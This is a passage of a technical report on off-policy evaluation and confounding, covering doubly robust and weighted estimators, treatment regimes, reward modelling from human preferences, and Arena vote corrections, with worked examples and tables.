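| 6 (right) | 75% | 7.6 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 75% | 9.4 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| 9 | 20% | 9.4 | 13.0 | 4.9 |

The bias of the doubly robust estimate is a product:

0.6 × (error in the prediction) × (1 − true chance / assumed chance)

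Two small errors therefore multiply to give a very small one. But in the last row, the assumed chance is so far off that the correction makes the estimate worse than the predictions alone. In a randomised trial the analyst knows the true chance, so poor predictions don't bias the result, but they can when the data come from hospital records, where the true chance is unknown.

More robust estimators can also be less precise. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Barrett, Henderson and Rosthøj, 2013) uses simulations to compare two ways of estimating the best treatment regime. A regression method was more precise than a doubly robust method when the regression method's models were right, but performed worse when they were wrong.

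### Ten useful episodes out of ten thousand

In a single-stage problem, no standard estimator can have a variance, multiplied by the number of episodes, below a bound given in *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (2026):

variance across situations of the policy's mean outcome + E[ sum over a of π(a | x)² × σ²(x, a) / b(a | x) ]

Here x is the situation and σ² is the variance of outcomes after action a. If the policy always takes an action that the logging policy took 1% of the time, the noise term is 100 times as large as it would be if the logging policy had always taken that action.

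If scores in the trial have a standard deviation of 2 within each group, the bound is 10.24, which gives a standard error of 0.23 for 200 patients. Simple weighting does much worse, partly because its result depends on where the scale starts.

| Estimator | Standard error | After adding 100 to every score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, dividing by the number of patients | 0.40 | 5.8 |
| Weighting, dividing by the total weight | 0.24 | 0.24 |
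| Doubly robust, with correct predictions | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The number of stages matters far more. If there are two equally likely actions at each of T stages, an episode agrees with a given deterministic policy with probability 1 in 2ᵀ. When T is 10, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 episodes agree, and each of those has a weight of 1,024. If half of all episodes under the policy succeed, the simple weighted estimate of the success rate has a standard error of 0.23, which makes it almost useless because the rate has to be between 0 and 1. Dividing by the total weight reduces the standard error to about 0.16, the same as running the policy ten times. With 14 stages, there is a 54% chance that none of the 10,000 episodes agrees with the policy.

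Searching for the best treatment regime excludes patients in the same way. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* describes how patients get zero weight if their later treatments differ from the estimated best ones, so fewer remain as the calculation moves back towards the first stage. To address this, the paper adds predicted outcomes, as the doubly robust estimator does.

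Another remedy is to let similar regimes share data. A marginal structural model is a simple formula for the average outcome of every treatment sequence. An example in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* is

risk = 0.66 − 0.14 a₁ − 0.04 a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are 1 if the patient is treated at that stage and 0 otherwise. The formula describes four sequences with three numbers. With ten stages, a formula of the same kind would describe 1,024 sequences with 11 numbers, so episodes that differ from the sequence of interest at one stage would still be informative. It would be biased if the treatments interacted in ways the formula omitted.

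It also helps if the logging policy resembles the new one. If the two agree 90% of the time at each of ten stages, about 3,500 of 10,000 episodes are usable instead of ten. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the choice of logging policy as a problem to solve before collecting data. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot should open with a clarifying question could randomise only that choice. If the chatbot otherwise behaves the same way, half of the conversations match each policy, however long they are.

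### Truncated and normalised weights

Extreme weights also arise in one-stage problems. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients are in average health and doctors switch half of them, with a mean score of 6 afterwards. The other 100 are frail, and doctors switch only 2% of them, with a mean score of 1. The value of switching everyone is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. But estimating this value relies on about two frail patients, each with a weight of 50, and there is a 13% chance that the doctors switched no frail patients.

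The usual response is truncation. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* gives the rule as replacing each estimated probability p with

max( ε, min( p, 1 − ε ) )

With ε at 0.05, the frail patients' weight falls from 50 to 20. If the analyst divides by the total weight, the expected totals now give

(450 × 2 × 6 + 2 × 20 × 1) / (900 + 40) = 5.79

The estimate varies less but is too high, because frail patients now count for less than their share. More data from these doctors would not correct this bias, however much was collected. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* found the same tradeoff in 1,000 simulated datasets. Without truncation, the estimated survival curves varied widely, especially for patients who were never treated. Truncation reduced the variation but introduced bias. Trimming removes the patients with extreme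 probabilities altogether, so the estimate applies only to the patients who remain.

Normalising the weights, which means dividing each by their total, usually reduces the error. In the ten-stage example, if 14 episodes happened to match the new policy and 11 of them succeeded, simple weighting would estimate a success rate of 11 × 1,024 / 10,000 = 113%. Normalising gives 11/14, or 79%. It also introduces some bias in small samples, though this disappears as episodes accumulate. With only one logged episode, for example, the normalised weight is always 1, so the estimate reflects the logging policy instead of the new one.

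*Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* describes stabilised weights, which replace the 1 in "one over the probability" with the overall proportion of patients who got that treatment. *Evaluating dose response from flexible dose clinical trials* explains that without stabilising, multiplying probabilities over many visits lets a few observations dominate. Stabilising shrinks everyone's weight by the same factor, so each frail patient still counts 25 times as much as a typical one.

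### When two treatments are almost equally good

Estimating the value of the best regime is harder than estimating the value of a fixed one. Suppose switching and a higher dose both have a true average score of 5, with 60 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 2. Chance will make one of them look better, and Q-learning will use the higher observed average, which overestimates the true value by 0.15 on average. If the true averages were 6 and 4, Q-learning would almost always pick the right treatment, and its estimate would have practically no bias.

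More data does not solve this in the usual way, because the bias at a tie shrinks only as fast as the standard error. With 100 times as many patients, both are a tenth as large. The estimate's distribution therefore never approaches a bell curve centred on the true value, and the usual confidence interval can be wrong at any sample size. Statisticians call such inference irregular. Ertefaie therefore assumes a unique best treatment at each decision when he proves that his estimates are approximately normal in large samples. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) addresses the case without that assumption.

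A near tie between treatments hardly matters for choosing one, because either will do, but it does matter for claims about how good the chosen regime is. A simple precaution is to choose the regime with half of the data and estimate its value with the other half. Ordinary confidence intervals then apply, because the regime is fixed before the second half is used.

### Ratings that arrive at the end

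Human feedback on an AI system often consists of one rating per episode. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023), Gao, Gao and colleagues tried to predict such ratings for policies that had not produced the data. If people rated each step, an analyst could weight the rating for step t using only the actions up to that step. Gao and colleagues prove that this weighting lowers the variance under certain conditions. In the ten-stage example, 5,000 episodes would help to estimate the first reward, but only ten would help to estimate the last. A single rating at the end has to be weighted using the actions from the whole episode.

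They estimate the step ratings with a neural network that splits the final rating into parts that add up to it. A penalty encourages similar situations and actions to get similar parts. Standard estimators then use these parts as rewards. Many splits add up to the same rating, so the result depends on what the program counts as similar. The network also uses later steps when it estimates the rating of an earlier one, and a weight that covers only the steps up to the earlier one does not correct for those later actions. The lower variance may therefore come with some bias.

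One experiment involved four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in their brains. A policy adjusted the stimulation strength every two seconds for at least ten minutes. Half of the final score was the patient's satisfaction, and the rest came from measurements of hand movement and tremor. For each patient, the researchers predicted the scores of six policies and checked the predictions against more than 100 minutes of testing per policy. Correlations between the final scores and the automatic reward used in training ranged from −0.28 to −0.60, so the automatic reward could not replace the final scores. On average, the method predicted the scores more accurately than two simpler ways of dividing up the final score.

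The other experiment involved 1,288 students in a university statistics course. For each of 12 problems, a tutoring program either had the student work alone, gave hints or showed the solution. The final score was the student's improvement between two exams, which is an outcome rather than a judgement. The experiment used data from 1,148 students in the first four years to predict the results of four policies that the course used with 140 students in the fifth year.

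| Estimator | Error when the last step gets the whole score | Error with guessed step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (predictions only) | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The doubly robust estimator did worst in both columns. Three choices on each of 12 problems allow 531,441 sequences, so 1,148 students provide little data for learning good predictions or good weights. The guessed scores also did not help pick the best policy. With weighting, the average loss from choosing the policy that looked best was 0.41, compared with 0.36 before, though the uncertainty was large.

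### Win probability from old comparisons

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether developers need new human judgements for every new language model. They measured how often the response a model ranks first is also the one that people prefer. On 500 prompts with seven responses each, they treated Phi3 as the logging policy and evaluated blends of it with Llama 3. Ordinary weighting was the least accurate method, but it improved a great deal when applied to the set of responses shown, ignoring their order, because the order did not affect which response people preferred. With only two responses per prompt, predictions alone worked well, mainly because people's choices were close to even, so guessing 50% every time was nearly right.

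The win probability of a new policy over the logging policy has a simple formula. If both responses in each logged pair came from the logging policy, then

win probability = ½ × average weight of the winning response

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, prove this by using each pair twice, once for each response. Suppose the old chatbot asks a clarifying question 20% of the time and the new one 60%, and people prefer a response with a question 70% of the time. Responses with a question have a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and the others have a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. In 1,000 old pairs, the winner asks a question about 264 times:

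½ × (264 × 3 + 736 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 58%

Comparing two new policies with each other would require multiplying two weights for each pair, which increases the variance.

Xu and colleagues add a preference model to get a doubly robust estimate. They tested it on film reviews written by a language model, with a sentiment classifier as the judge. The true win probability was 0.681. They used random numbers as the wrong preference model and the model from before fine-tuning as the wrong logging policy. Over 500 simulations, the estimate improved steadily with more data if either the preference model or the logging policy was right. If both were wrong, it barely improved after 800 pairs.

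They then trained models to maximise the estimate. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4o, the resulting model won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. On dialogue, one version did best and another did only about as well as DPO. The training program limits extreme weights to keep training stable, which introduces some of the bias that truncation causes.

The weights are a serious obstacle for language models, which write in tokens (words or parts of words). If a new model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004.

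One way round this is to estimate the win rates of existing models, which can write their own responses, so that only the human judgements are missing. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) weight the judgements using the probability that a pair of models was shown to a judge. In their simulations, the doubly robust 95% confidence intervals for average win rates contained the truth 94% to 97% of the time, compared with at most 20% for intervals from predictions alone. Intervals for the method's scores based on the Bradley-Terry model contained the truth 85% to 90% of the time. On 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots, the intervals from predictions alone had almost no width, which would give false confidence in the ranking of 20 models. Frauen and colleagues warn that estimates are still unstable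 when judges rarely see some pairs.

### Choosing the best of many responses

Best-of-N sampling avoids the product of token probabilities. This policy draws N responses from a model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, show that if ties are negligible, a logged response needs a weight of

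N × Fᴺ⁻¹

where F is the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. With N = 8, a median response has a weight of 0.06 and the very best has a weight of 8. The weight never exceeds N, however long the response is, and the analyst can estimate F from fresh samples without knowing any token probabilities.

In an artificial test with a deliberately faulty prediction model, the results were:

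| N | Estimator | Bias | Width of 95% interval | Interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Predictions only | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Weighting | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Predictions only | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Weighting | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

At N = 256, bad predictions made the doubly robust interval wider than the weighting interval, though the wider interval was more reliable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the predictions were more useful, and the weighting intervals at N = 256 were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones.

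Those mathematics tests also show why the developer needs an estimate. As N increased, the reward model's score for the chosen response kept rising, but accuracy could peak and then fall. Picking the N with the highest estimated value is vulnerable to the problem of near ties, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore also propose a cautious rule: use a larger N only if the whole confidence interval for the improvement, adjusted for the number of options tried, is above zero. With a weak reward model and a strong language model, this rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate.

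## Confounding in treatment records and in preference data

The trial of drugs A and B gave usable estimates because the researchers randomly chose which non-responders would switch. Estimates from ordinary hospital records can be confounded, because how sick a patient is affects both the treatment and the result. Preference data can be confounded in a similar way, because people choose what to ask, which chatbot to use and whether to rate the answer.

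### A better regime that looks worse

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Its doctors mostly used Switch for severe cases and Stay for mild ones.

| | Recovered on Switch | Recovered on Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe illness | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

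Switch is 10 points better for mild cases and 10 points better for severe ones, yet 14 points worse overall. If everyone had followed Switch, 70% would have recovered, against 60% for Stay. Inverse probability weighting finds this because mild patients had a 20% chance of Switch and severe ones an 80% chance:

(90 × 5 + 200 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 70%

The same table describes a company that sends its hardest questions to its best chatbot and then compares average ratings, if easy and hard prompts take the place of mild and severe illness.

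### Three conditions for trusting the records

The correction works only under three conditions.

Consistency means that the recorded result for a patient who followed a regime is the one they would have had if someone had assigned it to them. It fails when one label covers several treatments, such as two doses of drug B. The name of an AI model can hide similar differences. Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote, lists Claude Opus 5 separately at high and at maximum effort, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It has also listed one image model under several names because different companies hosted it.

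Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment. A company that routes all medical questions to one chatbot violates it.

The last condition is no unmeasured confounding at each stage. Among patients with the same recorded history up to a decision, those who then got B and those who got more A must be groups that would have done equally well, on average, on the same treatment. This has to hold at every decision, because a doctor may notice something new between visits and never write it down. No test on the records can confirm it. AI logs have an advantage when they contain every input the chatbot used to choose its action, because then nothing outside the log can have influenced the choice. But the condition can still fail when a person picks the chatbot, for example by saving the slow, expensive one for important questions.

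Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the same conditions to comparisons of responses. The treatment is the prompt x with two responses y and y′, and the outcome is the person's choice. Let L(x; y, y′) be 1 if the person would choose y on seeing these texts, and 0 otherwise. Under the three conditions,

E[ L(x; y, y′) ] = E[ L | the person saw x, y and y′ ]

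so the choice rates in the data are the ones that random assignment of texts would give. Positivity is hopeless for exact texts, since hardly any pair occurs twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask for it at the level of features, such as how truthful a response is and how well it follows instructions.

Even near-failures of positivity make reward models less accurate. In one of their experiments, a formula based on those two features made the choices, and the correlation between the features varied across training sets. With no correlation, the reward model predicted 64.5% of choices correctly on test pairs where the features conflicted. With a correlation of 0.9, it predicted only 57.8% correctly, although its accuracy on pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation in the real dataset they started from is 0.63.

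### When earlier treatment changes the confounder

The usual way to handle a recorded confounder is to include it in a regression, which amounts to comparing patients who are equally sick. When treatment has several stages, this can give wrong estimates even if the records are complete.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 patients gets a drug in the first eight weeks. The drug works by preventing severe illness. At week eight, 25% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 75% of untreated patients. Doctors then give a second course to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of those with mild illness. The final score is 10 for patients who were mildly ill at week eight and 4 for those who were severely ill, and the second course adds 2 points for anyone who gets it.

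If every patient had both courses, the average would be 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 10 + 2 = 10.5. With no treatment it would be 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5, so the true benefit is 5.

| Method | Estimated benefit of both courses |
|---|---|
| Compare patients treated twice with patients never treated | 1.1 |
| Regression that includes severity at week eight | 2.0 |
| Weighting at each stage | 5.0 |

The plain comparison fails because the second course went mostly to the sicker patients. The regression corrects for this by adjusting for severity at week eight, but it then misses the effect of the first course. That course helped only by preventing severe illness, so it makes no difference to the score among patients with the same severity at week eight, and the regression estimates its effect as zero. Because severity is a confounder for the second decision and a result of the first, the regression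 gives a wrong answer whether it includes severity or leaves it out.

A further bias can arise if some patients have a weak heart that nobody recorded. Patients who became severely ill despite taking the drug are more likely to have a weak heart than untreated patients who are severely ill, so comparing the two groups would make the drug look harmful.

Weighting never compares patients by their severity at week eight. Of the 500 patients who got the first course, 125 became severe and 375 were mild. Doctors treated 100 of the severe patients again, so each gets a weight of 1.25, and 75 of the mild patients, so each gets a weight of 5. The weighted group has 125 severe and 375 mild patients, as if the doctors had treated everyone twice. Its average is 10.5. The weights (doubled, to allow for the first coin toss) undo the doctors' preference for treating sick patients without removing the drug's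 effect on sickness.

Conversations with a chatbot have this structure. A clarifying question in the first turn makes the user's second message clearer. The clarity of that message affects both what the chatbot does next, such as whether it searches the web, and how good the final answer is. An analyst who compares only conversations in which the user's second message is equally clear will conclude that clarifying questions are useless.

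### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

If the hospital had never recorded severity, the analyst would see only the last row of the first table, 58% against 72%. Xu and colleagues' doubly robust estimate would not help, because it protects against a bad model of the recorded variables, and severity would not be one of them.

One option is to assume nothing. Of the 1,000 patients, 290 recovered on Switch. The 500 who followed Stay might all have recovered on Switch, or none of them might have, so the value of Switch is between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, the value of Stay is between 36% and 86%. These bounds are always valid, but they are seldom useful because they can never rule out that the two regimes are equally good.

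Sensitivity analysis sits between assuming nothing and assuming that no confounder exists. The analyst supposes that a hidden factor multiplies or divides a patient's odds of getting Switch by at most Λ, and works out the range of values that fits the records. (With Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.)

| Λ | Value of Switch | Value of Stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 48% to 65% | 65% to 77% |
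| 4 | 36% to 74% | 45% to 83% |
| No limit | 29% to 79% | 36% to 86% |

The ranges meet at Λ = 1.5, so a fairly weak hidden factor could produce Stay's whole 14-point lead. Suppose half of the patients have a hidden condition, and 60% of them got Switch, compared with 40% of the others. Patients with the condition recover 30% of the time on either regime, and everyone else always recovers. The regimes are then equally good, but Switch has 300 × 0.3 + 200 = 290 recoveries and Stay has 200 × 0.3 + 300 = 360, just as in the records. In the actual example, severity changes the odds by a factor of 4, and the true values of 70% and 60% are inside the ranges in that row.

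The hard part is choosing a plausible Λ. Analysts often compare it with the effects of the confounders they recorded. If age changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.3, for example, a hidden confounder that changes them by a factor of 4 would be surprising. *PUID* (2026) turns a similar idea into a formula for recommender systems, where what users see depends partly on things the data omit. It sets a separate bound for each user and item, and allows hidden features less influence when the recorded features better explain which items the user saw. This is a reasonable default, but it is also an assumption, since recording a patient's age doesn't reduce the effect of a doctor's unrecorded hunch on treatment.

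### People who write their own prompts and choose what to rate

Pairing two responses to the same prompt removes the error in the first table but leaves another, because the person who judges the pair often wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about obscure topics and also like technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that everyone who asks about those topics wants technical answers, and so score such answers too highly when a worried patient asks.

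Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a dataset with two groups of labellers. One group judged helpfulness and mostly wrote requests for assistance, while the other judged harmlessness and wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When the labeller's aim always matched the type of prompt in the training data, all three of their reward models were right just under 55% of the time on mismatched cases, such as a labeller interested in helpfulness judging a provocative prompt. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched cases. A model trained with a penalty for encoding the labeller's aim did best, especially when such cases were rare, but they had given it each labeller's aim, which real datasets don't record.

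Raters also decide whether to rate at all. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 80% of its users, and 1% of satisfied users click thumbs up while 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down. In 10,000 conversations there will be 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, which looks like 29% satisfaction. The counts would be the same if 50% of users were satisfied and the click rates were 1.6% and 4%, so clicks alone can't distinguish these cases, however many are collected.

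*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with 34% positive ratings and a corrected figure of 83%. In the paper's simulations, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic was off by 22 to 33 points when it used only the clicks. Adding rough outside information about how often each kind of click arrives reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

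Rankings are more robust than levels here. If q is the share of satisfied users, the odds of a thumbs-up among the clicks are

q / (1 − q) × (click rate of satisfied users) / (click rate of dissatisfied users)

If two chatbots have the same click rates, the second factor is the same for both, so the better one still ranks higher. The comparison fails if a chatbot affects the click rates, for example by ending each answer with a cheerful request for feedback.

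Passive signals have the same problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the only signal is that a user copied a response. Users copy a response only if they like it and have a reason to copy it, and they copy factual answers far more than friendly conversation. The method estimates the two probabilities separately and uses them to divide the uncopied responses into liked and disliked ones. The paper proves that the result is unbiased if those estimated divisions are right. That condition is hard to meet, because a copy rate of 40% could mean that half of users like the response and 80% of those copy it, or that 80% like it and half of those copy it.

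### Facts that the rater or the reward model cannot see

Labellers' aims are an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference training ranks responses by Borda count, meaning their average win rate against the alternatives. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70% and it ranks first, although most people prefer A.

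The problem is worse when the rater lacks the relevant information. A rater who sees only a chatbot's final message can't tell whether it ran the tests it claims to have run. Replacing the rater with a language model may not help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that revised their work using feedback from users resolved 9% to 32% more cases than models without it, but language-model judges frequently preferred the versions written without feedback. The judges tended to fail on the same cases that the models couldn't fix without feedback. The paper's tentative explanation is that users supply information the models don't have. A developer who used such a judge to choose between the two policies would often choose the worse one.

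### Recording which policy produced an episode

Luck is just noise when it is equally likely to help every policy. It does more harm when a program cannot tell luck from the policy behind an episode. Suppose drug A leads to a return of 20 with careful follow-up and 0 with careless follow-up, while drug B leads to 10 either way. Comparisons from a careful clinic will favour A, while those from a careless clinic will favour B. A program that sees the two sets mixed will treat A as a gamble, even though A is the right choice for anyone who follows up carefully.

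Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, call this likelihood mismatch, and avoid it by labelling every episode with its policy. They assume that people judge each step by

score = Q_π(s, a) − V*(s)

Q_π is the expected return if the policy π that produced the episode continues after action a, and V* is the expected return under the best policy. At the careful clinic, A scores 20 − 20 = 0 and B scores 10 − 20 = −10. At the careless one, A scores −20 and B still scores −10. The two clinics' preferences are now consistent, and both imply that the best policy starts with A. An earlier method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), scores every step as if the best policy had produced the episode, so it scores A at 0 at both clinics and can't explain the careless clinic's choices.

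Training does not need a separate reward function. It makes the actions in preferred clips more likely, pulls the learned policy towards the policies behind preferred clips, and pushes it away from the policies behind rejected ones. Cho and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot tasks. One set of clips came from similar policies, and another mixed in weaker policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. The training data compared either all pairs of clips or one pair per clip. These are average success rates over the six tasks:

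| Training data | CPL | Reward-based method (P-IQL) | Policy-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, all pairs | 51% | 63% | 68% |
| Similar policies, one comparison per clip | 51% | 69% | 72% |
| Mixed policies, all pairs | 34% | 52% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, one comparison per clip | 40% | 58% | 66% |

Results on individual tasks differed a good deal from the averages. In the last row, the policy-labelled method reached 84% on picking objects from a bin, against 48% for P-IQL, but P-IQL was ahead on three of the six tasks. When Cho and colleagues replaced the true labels with a guess (that a policy always takes the actions seen in the clip), performance changed little for similar policies but fell substantially for mixed ones. So the labels matter where the theory predicts. The evidence is weaker because a trained program, rather than a person, chose between clips by their estimated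 regret, which is the rule that the method assumes people follow.

Real judgements may depend much more on outcomes. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 to 5. Their final dataset covered 25,370 intensive-care stays. The model's input also included how sick the patient was at the start, but the scale ranks every survivor above everyone who died, regardless of how good their care was. The fitted reward function can adjust for severity as far as the records capture it. The resulting policies were associated with more days without organ support and similar mortality, but this evidence also comes from hospital records, so a hidden confounder could affect it.

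### Old comparisons and a new policy

The policy that produced an episode also matters once training moves on. A reward model learns from the responses of an initial model and then has to judge the responses of a policy that increasingly differs from it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that unlimited comparisons would not solve this. If no available reward model is exactly right, the one that fits the old responses best is generally not the one that fits the new responses best. Their remedy is to refit the reward model with each old comparison weighted by

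π(chosen) × π(rejected) / ( π₁(chosen) × π₁(rejected) )

where π₁ is the initial model and π the current one. No new judgements are needed. Positivity holds on paper, because a language model gives every possible text some probability.

A pair of the 200-token responses in the earlier example would have a weight of about 300 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. This turns 300 million into 1.02, so the correction they applied to language models was very mild.

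The method still improved a small model's summaries. With another reward model standing in for human judges, the model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, it rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. But the method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the initial model. In a single-run test, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%. Changing the penalty without any reweighting raised it to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the full method's gain.

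### Public votes between language models

Arena's votes are the largest public attempt to rank AI policies from comparisons of episodes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks a winner. Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes count only if the visitor makes them before seeing the names, and that the site draws new models after every vote. Botnation (2026), a company blog, put the total for text at about 7.1 million votes on 369 models in July 2026. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into one score per model. In its autumn 2026 list of the best text models at each price, Arena gives these scores, to which the last column adds the win rate that they imply on the usual Elo scale:

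| Model | Score | Implied win rate of Claude Fable 5 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (high effort) | 1506 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 1505 | 50% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1500 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1493 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1475 | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1317 | 75% |

The site picks the models at random, so prompts differ in difficulty between models only by chance. This removes confounding by prompt without users having to describe how hard their questions were. Some pairs of models are compared more often than others because new models have had less time to collect votes. LMArena, as the site was then called, corrected for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of how often its pairing appeared, which widened the confidence intervals.

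Votes can still be biased when the models are chosen at random. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. It found two biases in these votes: people favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns. People choose which model they chat with, so the second bias helps popular organisations. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them. It also drops these comparisons when the user skips the vote. If some models' answers make people more likely to skip, the remaining votes are no longer a random sample.

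The most disputed correction concerns style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. For length they use

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) both call length a confounder. The report adjusts a rival ranking for length, formatting and loading time.

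Length is not a confounder by the definition in this report's medical examples, because it doesn't influence which model the site picks. The model comes first and determines the length, much as the first course of the drug determined severity at week eight. Adjusting for length therefore changes the question. Suppose a wordy model averages 500 tokens against a rival's 300, so z is 0.25, and wins 60% of votes, which is a log odds of 0.41. If the coefficient on length is 2, length contributes 0.5 to the log odds, and the adjusted log odds are −0.09, or a 48% win rate. The 60% is how often voters prefer the wordy model as it is, while the 48% estimates how often they would prefer it if both models wrote answers of the same length. Since Arena's ratings use style control, the win rates in the table may be closer to the length-adjusted kind.

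The second question makes sense for a developer who can tell the model to be brief, or who thinks voters are wrong to be impressed by length. But it is harder to answer, because nobody randomised length. Li and colleagues point out that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and regression would then attribute some of the effect of quality to length. They propose randomised trials, which would settle the matter by asking the same model for long and short answers at random and seeing which ones win. Correcting for whether an answer appears on the left or right avoids this difficulty, because the model does not affect where its answer appears on the screen.

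### What comparing whole policies changes

If a developer runs each policy on the same random sample of prompts, the policies face equally difficult prompts and luck averages out. The developer also knows which policy produced each episode. Confounders that are affected by earlier actions no longer bias the comparison, because each policy is assigned once, at the start, and nobody has to work out how much each stage contributed to the result.

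Seeing more episodes does not reveal the facts hidden from a rater. The overseers may still be unrepresentative, and their reasons for volunteering may be related to their opinions of the policies.

Comparing batches of ordinary records creates a new danger, because the larger sample reduces the noise that might have made the overseer hesitate but leaves all of the confounding. In the hospital example at the start of this section, a random Stay patient does better than a random Switch patient 30% of the time and worse 16% of the time, and the rest are ties. An overseer who compares 50 records of each will see more recoveries with Stay about 92% of the time. Someone also has to choose the 50 records, and an overseer who knows which company's policy is which may judge by the name. Arena avoids that by hiding the names, which is harder to do with a written description of how a policy behaves.

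## Ranking treatment regimes in one randomised trial

Randomly assigning each patient to a whole regime removes confounding, but it is wasteful when the regimes overlap. Half of all patients get the same drugs under Switch as under Stay, so a trial with a separate group for each regime collects the same information twice. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, avoids this by randomising patients again at later stages, so that one patient can count towards several regimes.

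### Regimes embedded in a trial

The earlier trial of 400 patients randomised non-responders between switching drugs and taking more of the same one. If it also randomised patients between two first drugs, it is a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART). Its design then includes four regimes, each followed by some of the patients, which statisticians call embedded regimes.

| Regime | Calculation | Value |
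|---|---|---|
| A, then switch if no response | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 | 7.6 |
| A, then more A if no response | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 | 6.4 |
| B, then switch if no response | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 | 7.2 |
| B, then more B if no response | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5.5 | 7.0 |

A trial that assigns people to fixed sequences, such as eight weeks of A followed by eight weeks of B, is not a SMART. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out that such a trial compares sequences, not regimes that depend on how the patient responds.

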